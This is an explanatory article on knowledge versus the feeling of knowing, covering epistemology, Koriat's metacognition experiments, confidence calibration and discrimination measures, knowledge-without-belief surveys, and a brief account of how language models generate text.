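# Knowledge and the feeling of knowing in people and language models

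## Knowing a fact and feeling that one knows it

Knowledge and the feeling of knowing usually occur together, but a person can know a fact without feeling sure of it, or feel sure of something false. Philosophers study knowledge in the field of epistemology. Psychologists study the feeling of knowing as part of metacognition, which is how people judge and regulate their own knowledge and thinking. Computer scientists have recently begun to study both in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

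Suppose you ask four people to name the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Ana says "Canberra" and feels sure because she has lived there. Beth also says "Canberra". She learned it at school, but she has forgotten the lesson and thinks she is guessing. Carl says "Sydney" and feels as sure as Ana. Dan doesn't know and says so.

| | Feels sure | Does not feel sure |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the capital** | Ana: "Canberra" | Beth: "Canberra", as a guess |
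| **Does not know it** | Carl: "Sydney" | Dan: no answer |

*Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* cites Carl's question as one to which many people, like him, reply "Sydney" with high confidence. In *General knowledge norms*, Wertgen and Richter (2023) collected 72,277 responses to general-knowledge questions from 512 German speakers, most of them students. About 37% of the responses were correct, a little under a quarter were wrong, and about 40% were blank. Participants were fairly confident in some of their wrong answers.

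### What it takes to know

The table concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing *that* something is the case, here that Canberra is the capital of Australia. On the usual view, knowing *what* the capital is also counts as propositional knowledge, because one knows it by knowing the proposition that answers the question. English also uses "know" for Ana's familiarity with the city and for her ability to find her way around it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge* classifies these as knowledge by acquaintance and knowing-how, though philosophers dispute whether knowing-how is a separate kind of knowledge.

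"Know" is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. Carl believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but he does not know it, however sure he feels. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. When a team comes from far behind to win in the last seconds, spectators may say they "knew" it was going to lose. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that "know" is not factive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026), most epistemologists take these sentences as exaggeration rather than literally.

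Truth is clearly not enough, so what else does knowledge require? The best-known proposal analyses knowledge as justified true belief. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes P; and
3. S has justification for believing P.

Philosophers often present this as the traditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that history a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled the analysis out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question. This makes Beth's place in the table controversial, because philosophers disagree about whether an examinee who thinks her correct answers are guesses believes them, and about whether she knows them.

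The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If Beth had never learned the answer and had picked Canberra by sticking a pin in a map, she would have said the same word with the same shrug, but she would not have known it was right. A belief can be justified in this sense even if the believer has never defended it and could not do so on demand. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though they would not know how to justify it.

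Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that a person can meet all three conditions for knowing something and still not know it. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has never counted them.

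Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in a belief is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it. Both assumptions are hard to give up. According to a diagnosis reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith had solid grounds for his belief but could still easily have been wrong, so the justification condition does not exclude luck, although it was meant to. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to exclude it, but none has won wide acceptance.

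In its simple form, reliabilism holds that S knows P if P is true, S believes P, and the belief came from a reliable cognitive process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. This last condition replaces justification, so S does not need evidence or reasons. Luck is still a problem for the theory, because a generally reliable process can reach the truth by accident in a particular case.

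Neither analysis mentions a feeling of knowing. Reading "belief" as "being sure" adds a feeling, and A. J. Ayer's definition, one of those Gettier attacked, did require the knower to be sure. But that feeling was only one of several conditions, and Carl meets it.

### Feelings, claims and attributions

Being sure of an answer also differs from what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one has an answer in memory, whether or not one can produce it now. Suppose Dan, after his blank, says that he would recognise the name if he saw it. Koriat's *Metamemory* discusses judgements of this kind, which people make after failing to recall something. The extreme case is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but is strongly convinced that they know it. A feeling of knowing is about a question, whereas confidence is about an answer the person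 already has in mind, which is either right or wrong. For example, somebody may feel certain that they have the capital of Australia in memory, come up with "Sydney", and then doubt it. The usual test of a feeling of knowing is whether the person can later pick out the right answer from a list. Koriat's experiments on where the feeling comes from show that it does not always match what people turn out to know.

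The verb "know" requires similar care. When Carl says "I know it's Sydney", he is sincere but wrong, because a person can't know something false, however sure he feels. When Beth says "I don't know, I'm guessing", a teacher who remembers the lesson might reply that she does know. People talking about their own knowledge go largely by how the answer strikes them. An observer can't feel what they feel, but can check whether the answer is true and may know something about how the person arrived at it.

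Observers also differ in how much they require before they say that someone knows a fact. When someone asks how many pupils in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who write "Vienna", whatever their grounds. The philosopher John Hawthorne used this example, and some epistemologists infer from such cases that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. Others think people are just using the word loosely in these cases. By the lightweight standard, Beth could count as knowing the fact because of her answer alone, provided that she believes it.

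### Two ways for confidence to be accurate

Confidence can match performance in two ways, which Koriat (2017) calls calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of them. Resolution, which many researchers call discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

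An invented example shows how researchers compute them. One person names eight capitals and rates each answer from 0% to 100%.

| Country | Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 90% | right |
| Australia | Sydney | 90% | wrong |
| Peru | Lima | 70% | right |
| Kenya | Nairobi | 70% | right |
| Norway | Oslo | 50% | right |
| Canada | Toronto | 50% | wrong |
| Turkey | Istanbul | 30% | wrong |
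| Kazakhstan | Almaty | 30% | wrong |

Mean confidence is 60% and four of the eight answers are right, so the person is overconfident by ten percentage points on average. Calibration proper looks at each level of confidence separately. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard index: at each level, take the gap between the rating and the share of right answers, square it, and average the squares over all the answers. The shares here are 50% at the 90% level, 100% at 70%, 50% at 50%, and 0% at 30%. With two answers at each level, the index is

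(0.4² + 0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.085,

where zero would be perfect. Two answers per level are far too few for a serious estimate (the share right can only be 0%, 50% or 100%), and real studies need many more.

Mean confidence can match the share of right answers even when individual ratings are poorly calibrated. If the person lowered every rating by ten points, the two would be equal, but the index would still be 0.075. The same caution applies to the German norms, in which about 62% of the answers people gave were right and mean confidence in those answers was 67% online and 61% in the laboratory. These figures are close, but they do not show that answers rated at 90% were right 90% of the time.

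Discrimination ignores the size of the ratings and looks only at their order. Pair each of the four right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. A pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher rating and discordant if the wrong answer has it. Paris outranks Toronto, Istanbul and Almaty, and ties with Sydney. Lima and Nairobi each outrank the same three and lose to Sydney. Oslo outranks Istanbul and Almaty, ties with Toronto, and loses to Sydney. That makes 11 concordant pairs (C), 3 discordant pairs (D) and 2 ties. The coefficient gamma, the usual measure in memory research, leaves the ties out:

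gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = (11 − 3) / (11 + 3) = 0.57.

Gamma runs from −1 to +1, with zero for no relation. The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cut-off in turn. The area equals the chance that a right answer, drawn at random, outranks a wrong answer drawn at random. With half credit for ties, it comes here to

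AUROC = (11 + 1) / 16 = 0.75,

where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties. In the example that formula gives 0.50 instead of 0.57, and the difference comes from the ties that gamma discards.

All three discordant pairs involve Sydney. Without the Australian question, gamma would be 1 and AUROC 0.96, so a single confident error accounts for most of the shortfall in discrimination. On a test full of such questions, discrimination can turn negative, meaning that higher confidence goes with worse answers. For example, an AUROC of 0.3 corresponds to a gamma of −0.4 if there are no ties. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found over 16 experiments that higher confidence went with correct answers on items that most people answered correctly, and with wrong answers on the rest.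 A discrimination score therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the person.

Neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other. If the person had rated every answer at 50%, calibration would be perfect, because half the answers are right, but the ratings would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse case, a subject who gets 60% of the answers right and rates every correct answer at 90% and every error at 80%. Her mean confidence is 86%, well above her performance, yet her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors.

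Sorting right answers from wrong ones has practical value. Higham and Higham give the case of an exam that penalises errors but not blanks. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the person in the example scores zero by answering everything and two by withholding the answers rated at 30%. Someone with the same four right answers and perfect discrimination would score four, and the difference is due entirely to how well each can tell which of their answers are right.

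Both measures have known faults. Gamma depends on how many levels the confidence scale has. For one invented set of 50 responses, Higham and Higham get 0.904 with ten levels, 0.915 with five and 0.932 with two. Fleming and Lau object that gamma also changes with a person's general readiness to give high ratings. They prefer AUROC in that respect, but it rises as the task gets easier. At the extreme, when someone answers purely by chance, nothing distinguishes their right answers from their errors. A higher AUROC can therefore reflect better knowledge of the subject without better self-assessment, which confounds comparisons between people, or models, that differ in how much they get right.

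### What a language model is

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A user then supplies a prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is". The model computes its hidden states, which are successive layers of numbers, from the prompt. It uses the last layer to compute an output distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. It might give "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1. These are probabilities of a word coming next given the text so far, not probabilities that a statement is true. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further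 as an assistant, using sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it replies to questions instead of merely continuing them. An assistant can also reply "I'm not sure", and it produces those words the same way it produces "Canberra", one token at a time from an output distribution.

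## Where the feeling of knowing comes from in people

When Dan leaves the question about Australia blank but says he would recognise the capital if he saw it, he makes a prediction about his own memory, and someone else can check it. The psychologist Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, was the first to check such predictions experimentally. His procedure has three steps:

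1. **Recall.** People try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?"
2. **Judge.** For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer.
3. **Recognise.** They take a multiple-choice test on those questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and in both the predictions were a fairly good guide to what people later recognised. By 1984, dozens of studies had used Hart's procedure or a variant of it. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the standard finding, which is that the predictions are reliably better than chance but far from perfect. In the paper's own experiment, 32 students picked the right answer out of four for 49% of the questions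 they had failed to recall, about twice the chance rate. Gamma between the feeling of knowing and recognition was only 0.29.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test. A student who recognises nothing can still get the right answer by guessing, one time in four, or by ruling out the other options, and some questions have more tempting wrong options than others. But this noise limits every predictor, and Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that how often other people could recall an answer predicted test results better than a person's own feeling of knowing. People's own feelings were still more accurate than the average feelings of other people, so they held some information about the person's own memory that the average missed.

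### Three accounts

Hart thought memory includes a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person cannot retrieve it. Psychologists call this the trace-access account, after the memory trace that the monitor detects. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk so a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save effort, because people could stop searching for things they had never learned.

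The account seems to fit everyday experience. Koriat (1995) gives the example of someone who is asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents and can reply "I have no idea" without searching memory. The account also fits tip-of-the-tongue states, which would arise when retrieval fails but the monitor still works.

The account explains the feeling's ordinary accuracy almost by assumption, since a monitor that detects stored answers will predict whether people recognize them. It has more trouble explaining errors. It also implies that the feeling should stay accurate when a wrong name comes to mind, because the monitor does not depend on the search for the answer.

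Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that the feeling of knowing comes from the question instead. On this cue-familiarity account, which Janet Metcalfe also developed, people quickly sense how familiar the words of a question are and use that to decide whether to search their memory for the answer. Familiarity is usually a fair guide. Someone who follows ballet will find the words of a ballet question familiar and will often know the answer. But anything else that makes the words familiar, such as having read them a few minutes earlier, should also strengthen the feeling, even if it teaches the person nothing about the answer.

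According to Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing comes from what a person retrieves while searching memory. When Dan tries to remember the capital of Australia, he may get an initial letter, a picture of a parliament building, or a vague sense of having heard the name on the news. The more of these clues he retrieves, and the more easily they come, the more strongly he feels that he knows the answer, even though he hasn't recalled the name. Koriat describes this as extrapolating from the present search to later ones: "if nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow".

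On Koriat's account, people can't directly tell right clues from wrong ones, so a wrong initial letter should raise the feeling of knowing just as a right one does. An older idea was that people base the feeling on retrieving part of the correct answer, so only right clues would raise it. On Koriat's account the feeling is still usually accurate, because most of what people retrieve from memory is right.

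All three accounts therefore predict Hart's result, and more evidence that the feeling is usually accurate will not decide between them. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which a question feels familiar, or brings a lot to mind, but the person does not have the answer.

### Making a question familiar

Reder produced such cases by priming, which means exposing people to something so that they process it more easily later. Her participants first judged how frequent various words were, then saw general-knowledge questions that contained some of those words. They became more likely to say, on a quick first impression, that they could answer those questions, but their recall and recognition of the answers did not improve correspondingly. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) review her studies and later ones in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*.

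Schwartz and Metcalfe got the same result with people who had already tried and failed to recall the answer. They also primed the answers, which generally did not change the feeling of knowing. This counts against the trace-access account, because a monitor that detects the answer in memory should respond when the person has just seen it.

Reder and Ritter showed people arithmetic problems and had them decide very quickly whether they already knew the answer or would have to work it out. The more often people had seen 25 + 39, the more readily they claimed to know the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39. The experimenters had never shown them those problems, so the feeling of knowing seems to have come from the familiar numbers and not from a stored answer.

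However, priming can bring answers to mind as well as make a question familiar. Metcalfe and her colleagues had people learn two lists of word pairs, and repeating the cue words from the first list in the second raised the feeling of knowing. But Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of these experiments, the repetition also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. Familiar questions usually bring things to mind, so although the priming studies are strong evidence against direct detection, they do not clearly separate familiarity from accessibility.

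The accuracy of feeling-of-knowing judgments also depends on what people think they are judging. Hart's definition combined a feeling that one knows the answer with a prediction that one could identify it later. *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective* reports substantially higher gammas when people attended to the prediction than when they judged what they believed they knew. The paper argues that this weakens the cue-familiarity account, presumably because a question should be equally familiar whichever of the two people are judging.

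### Questions that bring the wrong answer to mind

Koriat first tested his account with nonsense strings of four letters. People studied a string, later wrote down as many of its letters as they could, and rated their chances of recognising the whole string among others. The ratings rose with the number of letters they wrote, whether the letters were right or wrong. For a given number of letters, ratings were higher when people began to recall them sooner. In one experiment, the gamma correlation with recognition was 0.55 for the ratings and 0.58 for the number of letters. An observer who counted the letters, without knowing which were right, could have predicted recognition as well as the person did.

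Nonsense strings differ greatly from the names and facts that people struggle to recall in ordinary life. Someone who has just written down three letters may also feel obliged to give a high rating. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) therefore used general-knowledge questions, particularly deceptive ones, which draw more wrong answers than right ones. Carl's question about Australia is of this kind.

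In Experiment 1, Koriat gave 36 psychology students 95 questions in Hebrew, each with a one-word answer, and deliberately included many deceptive questions. For each question, the students wrote an answer if they had one, and then rated their chance, from 25% to 100%, of picking the right answer out of four. Hart's procedure skips questions that people answer correctly, as if they could be relied on to know that they were right, but Koriat thought this was part of what needed testing. After the ratings, the students took the four-option test.

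He scored each question by the share of students who gave any answer, right or wrong, and by the share of those answers that were right. He took the first score as a rough measure of how much the question brings to mind. For example, 14 students answered when asked to name the first Roman emperor, but none of them wrote Augustus, the correct answer. Only six answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six correctly wrote Zimmerman.

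Students' mean ratings were 94.8% after a right answer, 84.2% after a wrong one and 59.1% after none. Ratings after a wrong answer were thus much closer to those after a right answer than to those after no answer.

Gamma between ratings and recognition was 0.49 over all 95 questions, and all 36 students did better on the questions they had rated higher. Koriat separated the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers from the 37 "deceptive" ones that drew mostly wrong answers, leaving out six that split evenly. Gamma was 0.69 for the first group and −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the deceptive questions. When he split each student's ratings at the median, the higher ratings on deceptive questions averaged 94.3%, yet the students recognised the right answer to only 30.5% of those questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

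This analysis may be circular, because it used the same answers to classify the questions and to test the ratings. Koriat repeated it using only the cases in which a student had written nothing. Gamma was 0.50 on the ordinary questions and again −0.05 on the deceptive ones. This result is more convincing, because it uses some students' answers to predict whether the feelings of others, who had no answer, would be accurate.

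Students who wrote nothing also felt surer about questions that many other students had answered. To check that this did not simply reflect better knowledge, Koriat compared two sets of 37 questions with about the same proportion of right answers. About 65% of the students had answered the questions in the first set, and about 25% had answered those in the second. Even students who gave no answer rated the first set reliably higher, though their recognition did not differ significantly between the sets.

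Koriat had expected gamma on the deceptive questions to be negative, not zero. He suspected that a few students had good reason to be sure, perhaps because they had lived in Canberra, like Ana, and that their high ratings had offset the unjustified ones. In Experiment 2, he therefore read the questions aloud to 30 other students and asked for a rating within five seconds, before they could search their memory properly. He also reduced the options in the recognition test to two. He used all 37 deceptive questions, 37 ordinary ones that had drawn about as many answers, and 36 that bring almost nothing to mind. The results below exclude the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

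| Type of question | Mean rating | Right choices | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Brings little to mind | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

The students had the same feeling of knowing for ordinary and deceptive questions, although they did far better on the ordinary ones. They did no better on the deceptive questions than on questions that brought little to mind, but felt much surer about the deceptive ones. Gamma, the correlation between feeling of knowing and accuracy, was negative on the deceptive questions for 24 of the 30 students.

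The design of the test may partly explain the size of the negative gamma. The wrong option was a common wrong answer from Experiment 1, so students whom the question had misled then saw the misleading name as an option. With a less tempting wrong option, gamma might have stayed near zero. The equal ratings are more reliable evidence because the students gave them before seeing any options.

This account assumes that questions which draw answers from some people also bring more fragments to mind in those who can't answer them. Koriat tested this in Experiment 3, in which 18 students had 30 seconds per question to write down letters, numbers of syllables, similar-sounding words and anything else that came to mind. When they could not answer, they wrote about 0.38 clues per question for both ordinary and deceptive questions, against 0.17 for questions that bring little to mind. Ratings averaged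 70.0% when they had written a clue and 59.3% when they had written none. The clues were more often right on the ordinary questions. But clues were scarce, and Koriat found little sign that more accurate clues went with more accurate ratings.

The experiments suggest that people form the feeling of knowing in the same way for both kinds of question, but that what they remember differs. For the 37 ordinary questions, the number of answers given in Experiment 1 correlated 0.92 with the number of right answers, and 0.47 with the share of students who later recognised the right one. For the 37 deceptive questions, it correlated 0.94 with the number of wrong answers and −0.40 with recognition. Someone who judges by how much comes to mind, without checking whether it is true, will therefore predict later recognition well for ordinary questions and badly for deceptive ones. If most questions are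 ordinary, the feeling will usually be accurate because memory is usually accurate.

Koriat's experiments can't establish that last condition, because he picked the questions. He regards deceptive questions as atypical, and the German norms provide some support for this, since most of the answers people gave were right.

He concludes that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve. They still notice how much comes to mind and how quickly, which an observer often can't see, but on his account they have no other source of information about whether what comes to mind is right.

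### Why right answers felt surer

People were surer after right answers than after wrong ones, which fits the account less well. If they can't tell right information from wrong, they should be equally sure after both. In Experiment 1 their ratings were about ten points higher after right answers, and in Experiment 3 they averaged 95.8% after right answers and 87.5% after wrong ones. A defender of trace access could say that a monitor was faintly detecting which answers were correct.

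Koriat replies that right answers may come to mind more easily than wrong ones, and that people respond to this ease. In his experiments with letter strings, people recalled right information faster than wrong information, and faster recall went with higher ratings. For general knowledge he had only indirect evidence. Under the five-second limit, students gave answers to 12.3% of the ordinary questions but 7.2% of the deceptive ones, although the two sets had drawn about the same number of answers when students were not rushed. These results make his reply plausible, but he did not show that the difference in ratings disappears when recall speed is the same. He also allows that people may have been weighing the content of what they recalled.

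If there is a monitor, it must be inaccurate. After giving a wrong answer in Experiment 3, students rated their chance of choosing the right option at nearly 90%, but they then chose it only 34.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. However, Koriat acknowledges that accessibility also leaves much of the variation unexplained, and that ratings varied widely even among questions that bring almost nothing to mind.

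### Combining familiarity and accessibility

Familiarity may be part of what is missing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot start from a question in the 1995 study, "In which U.S. state is Yale University located?" None of the Israeli students got it right, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer estimated, on average, a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% of them did. When another group heard the same question about the College of William and Mary, nobody offered an answer, and they felt, correctly, that they did not know. The possible answers were the same American states in both cases, so the difference seems to be that the students had heard of Yale.

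Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that the two cues work in sequence. People first sense whether a question is familiar. If it isn't, they quickly give up and feel that they don't know the answer. If it is familiar enough, they search their memory, and whatever they find further strengthens the feeling of knowing. They consider whether the clues make sense together only later, if at all.

To test this, they wrote questions in sets of four. In one set, the questions were who composed and who choreographed the ballet *Swan Lake*, and the same for *The Legend of Joseph*, a ballet few of the students would have known. People can name far more composers than choreographers, so the questions about composers have more potential answers. The model predicts that this will raise the feeling of knowing, but mainly for *Swan Lake*, because people will hardly begin to search for an answer about the unfamiliar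 ballet. One might instead expect more potential answers to lower the feeling, since the right name is harder to find among many.

Forty students rated questions from 18 such sets, and the results broadly agreed with the prediction. Ratings averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones, and 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones. The difference between large and small categories was much bigger when the subject was familiar. The students recognised only 27.6% of the answers, barely above the chance rate of 25%, so their ratings varied systematically with the wording of questions they knew almost nothing about. The ratings followed the same pattern in the eight sets where nobody recalled a right answer, which is hard to explain if the feeling comes from detecting stored answers.

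The evidence for the proposed sequence was weaker. If familiarity comes first, category size should have little effect on immediate judgments. In a second experiment, 60 students decided whether to stake points on each question, half immediately after reading it and half after ten seconds. Category size had already affected the quick group's decisions, which took about 2.2 seconds. They staked points on 47.6% of the questions about large categories and 34.6% of those about small ones. Koriat and Levy-Sadot then reduced the average time to 1.7 seconds with another 20 students, and a smaller difference remained, at 55.4% against 47.6%.

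They respond by dividing accessibility in two. They suggest that some clues come to mind automatically while a person reads the question, and others come only from a deliberate search, which still depends on familiarity. This may be right, but they added it after seeing the results, and it makes early accessibility harder to tell apart from familiarity. They say the two generally go together in real life.

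Tip-of-the-tongue states raise a similar difficulty. In 1977, Koriat and Lieblich found that certain word definitions reliably put many different people into such a state. The feeling of knowing was too strong when a definition contained redundant information or when several other words roughly fitted it, as expected if people go by how much comes to mind. Schwartz and Smith later taught people about imaginary animals and asked them to recall the animals' names. Learning more about an animal made tip-of-the-tongue states more common only when the extra information was pictures, not facts about its diet and size. Accessibility also made a difference only when the cue was unfamiliar, which is the reverse of the *Swan Lake* result. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report this conflict and say the reasons for it are unclear.

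## Knowing without confidence, reasons or awareness of knowing

If the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, a person can have a fact in memory and still feel that they don't know it. Whether they know it depends on what knowledge requires, which might include confidence in the answer, reasons for it, or awareness of knowing it. Philosophers have tested each of these possible requirements by imagining people who lack it but still get something right, and not by luck.

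### The unconfident examinee

Beth, who says "Canberra" but thinks she is guessing, resembles a student called Jean in Colin Radford's *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966). Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him when Queen Elizabeth I died, he says 1603. He gets many other dates right too, though he feels he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he knew some English history after all. Radford's argument runs roughly as follows:

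1. Jean answers correctly that Elizabeth died in 1603.
2. He gets it right because he once learned the date and it stuck, not by a fluke.
3. Someone who gets a date right for that reason remembers it, and whoever remembers it knows it.
4. Jean feels he is guessing and denies knowing any such dates, so he does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.
5. Therefore Jean knows something that he does not believe.

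Steps 1 and 2 are part of the story, so critics have to reject step 3 or step 4. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, report that most defenders of the traditional view have accepted that Jean lacks the belief and inferred that he lacks the knowledge too. Unless these defenders have another reason to deny that he knows, they are assuming the view Radford is attacking. David Armstrong replied instead that the case is too unclear to test a theory.

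Radford wanted to show that knowledge does not require belief. Only the first three steps of his argument are needed to show the weaker conclusion that knowledge does not require feeling sure. A. D. Woozley had already argued for this weaker conclusion in the early 1950s. He pointed out that if knowing required being sure, examiners would often be wrong to credit nervous candidates in oral exams with knowledge.

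Philosophers disagreed for decades about what ordinary English speakers would say about Jean before Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) asked some, in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. In their version, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. Just as she reaches that question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, nothing comes to her, and she decides she will have to guess and writes "1603".

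They also wrote four other stories about people who seem to know something without fully believing it:

- A driver has read that a bridge is closed, but he is enjoying his music and drives towards it anyway.
- A professor sincerely says that student athletes are as capable as her other students, and has good evidence for it, but treats them as less intelligent.
- A woman has just watched a horror film in which aliens come out of taps, and she shouts when her friend turns one on.
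- A husband has overwhelming evidence of his wife's affair and refuses to accept it.

Passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin each read one story and answered one question. For each story, 30 people said whether the character knew the fact and 30 others said whether the character believed it.

| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfident examinee | 87% | 37% |
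| Absent-minded driver | 67% | 50% |
| Prejudiced professor | 63% | 23% |
| Frightened film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Self-deceived husband | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The gap between knowing and believing was statistically significant for the examinee, the professor and the film-watcher, and for the five stories combined.

People might have avoided saying that Kate "believes" the date because "knows" is the stronger word. To check this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gave another group a version in which she writes "1613", so she clearly doesn't know the date. Only 27% of that group said she believed it, so the strength of "knows" does not seem to explain the result.

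In another check, 77% said that Kate *thinks* that Elizabeth died in 1603, far more than said she believes it. English speakers often use "think" for what philosophers call belief, so this result suggests that many people who said Kate doesn't believe it were denying her something stronger than belief in the philosophers' sense. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect". That is possible, and only 50% said yes when a colleague repeated the survey, but the strongest case for knowledge without belief then depends on which verb the question uses.

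### Belief that panic hides

Rose and Schaffer accept that Kate knows the date, but they argue that she believes it too. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought that a person is consciously endorsing now, from dispositional belief, which is information a person has stored and available to endorse. Ana knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia even while she is asleep. If knowledge required occurrent belief, she would lose that knowledge every night, along with nearly everything else she knows. So if knowledge requires belief, it must be the dispositional kind.

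Kate's panic and her sense of guessing show that she has no occurrent belief about the date, but they don't show whether she has it stored in memory. Rose and Schaffer argue that she still does, and that it guides her hand when she "guesses" correctly.

One objection is that someone disposed to endorse an answer should endorse it when asked, and Kate doesn't do so in the exam. Rose and Schaffer reply that circumstances can mask a disposition, meaning that they stop it from showing without removing it. A glass in careful packaging does not break when someone hits it, but it is still fragile. On their view, Kate's panic masks her disposition in the same way, and she will probably recall the date easily once she calms down.

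Rose and Schaffer then ran their own surveys. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had asked some people about knowledge and others about belief, so their results could not show that any one person would say that someone knew something but did not believe it. Rose and Schaffer asked the same people both questions, and the result supported their opponents even more clearly, with 18 of 35 saying that Kate knew the date but did not believe it.

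Next they tried to make people think of dispositional belief. For one group, the question explained that "believe" meant Kate "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it". Another group read a story with an extra student, Dave, who had studied with Kate but was asleep in bed during the exam. These participants first said whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did, before answering the ordinary question about Kate.

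| How the survey asked about Kate's belief | Knows and believes | Knows but does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10 of 35 (29%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| With the explanation of "believe" | 28 of 46 (61%) | 9 of 46 (20%) |
| After the question about Dave | 25 of 53 (47%) | 10 of 53 (19%) |

When participants were asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, 55% ascribed both knowledge and belief to her. Results were similar for the story about the film-watcher, with 63% ascribing both after the explanation and 54% after a question about a sleeping friend.

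The explained question is weak evidence because it comes close to defining belief as stored information, and the story makes it plain that Kate has the information stored. People who said yes may just have been accepting the definition. The version with Dave is better evidence because it leaves the question about Kate unchanged. But fewer than half of the 53 people who got that version gave the most common answer, and 12 said Kate had neither knowledge nor belief, compared with 3 of 35 for the plain question.

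About one person in five still ascribed knowledge without belief after these changes. Rose and Schaffer suspect that this is mostly noise, since other minority answers were about as common, but they allow that speakers may really disagree.

Masking also fits Kate's case better than Jean's. Kate's panic is temporary, and an hour earlier she would have given the date with confidence. Jean and Beth are calm, and Jean has long thought that he knows no English history. Their low opinion of their own knowledge is a settled part of how they think, whereas packaging and panic interfere only temporarily. This makes it harder to say that their opinion masks a belief. Rose and Schaffer could still reply that the information is stored and guides the answer. The case would then depend on whether stored information that guides behaviour is enough for belief.

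Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think it is enough for knowledge but not for belief. They build on Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that "know" describes a capacity to get things right, whereas "believe" describes a tendency. A juggler may have the capacity to keep six balls in the air even if most attempts fail. Similarly, the prejudiced professor can act on what she has learned about athletes, but she does not tend to. On this account, belief requires some consistency in thought and behaviour, and people like Kate are borderline cases.

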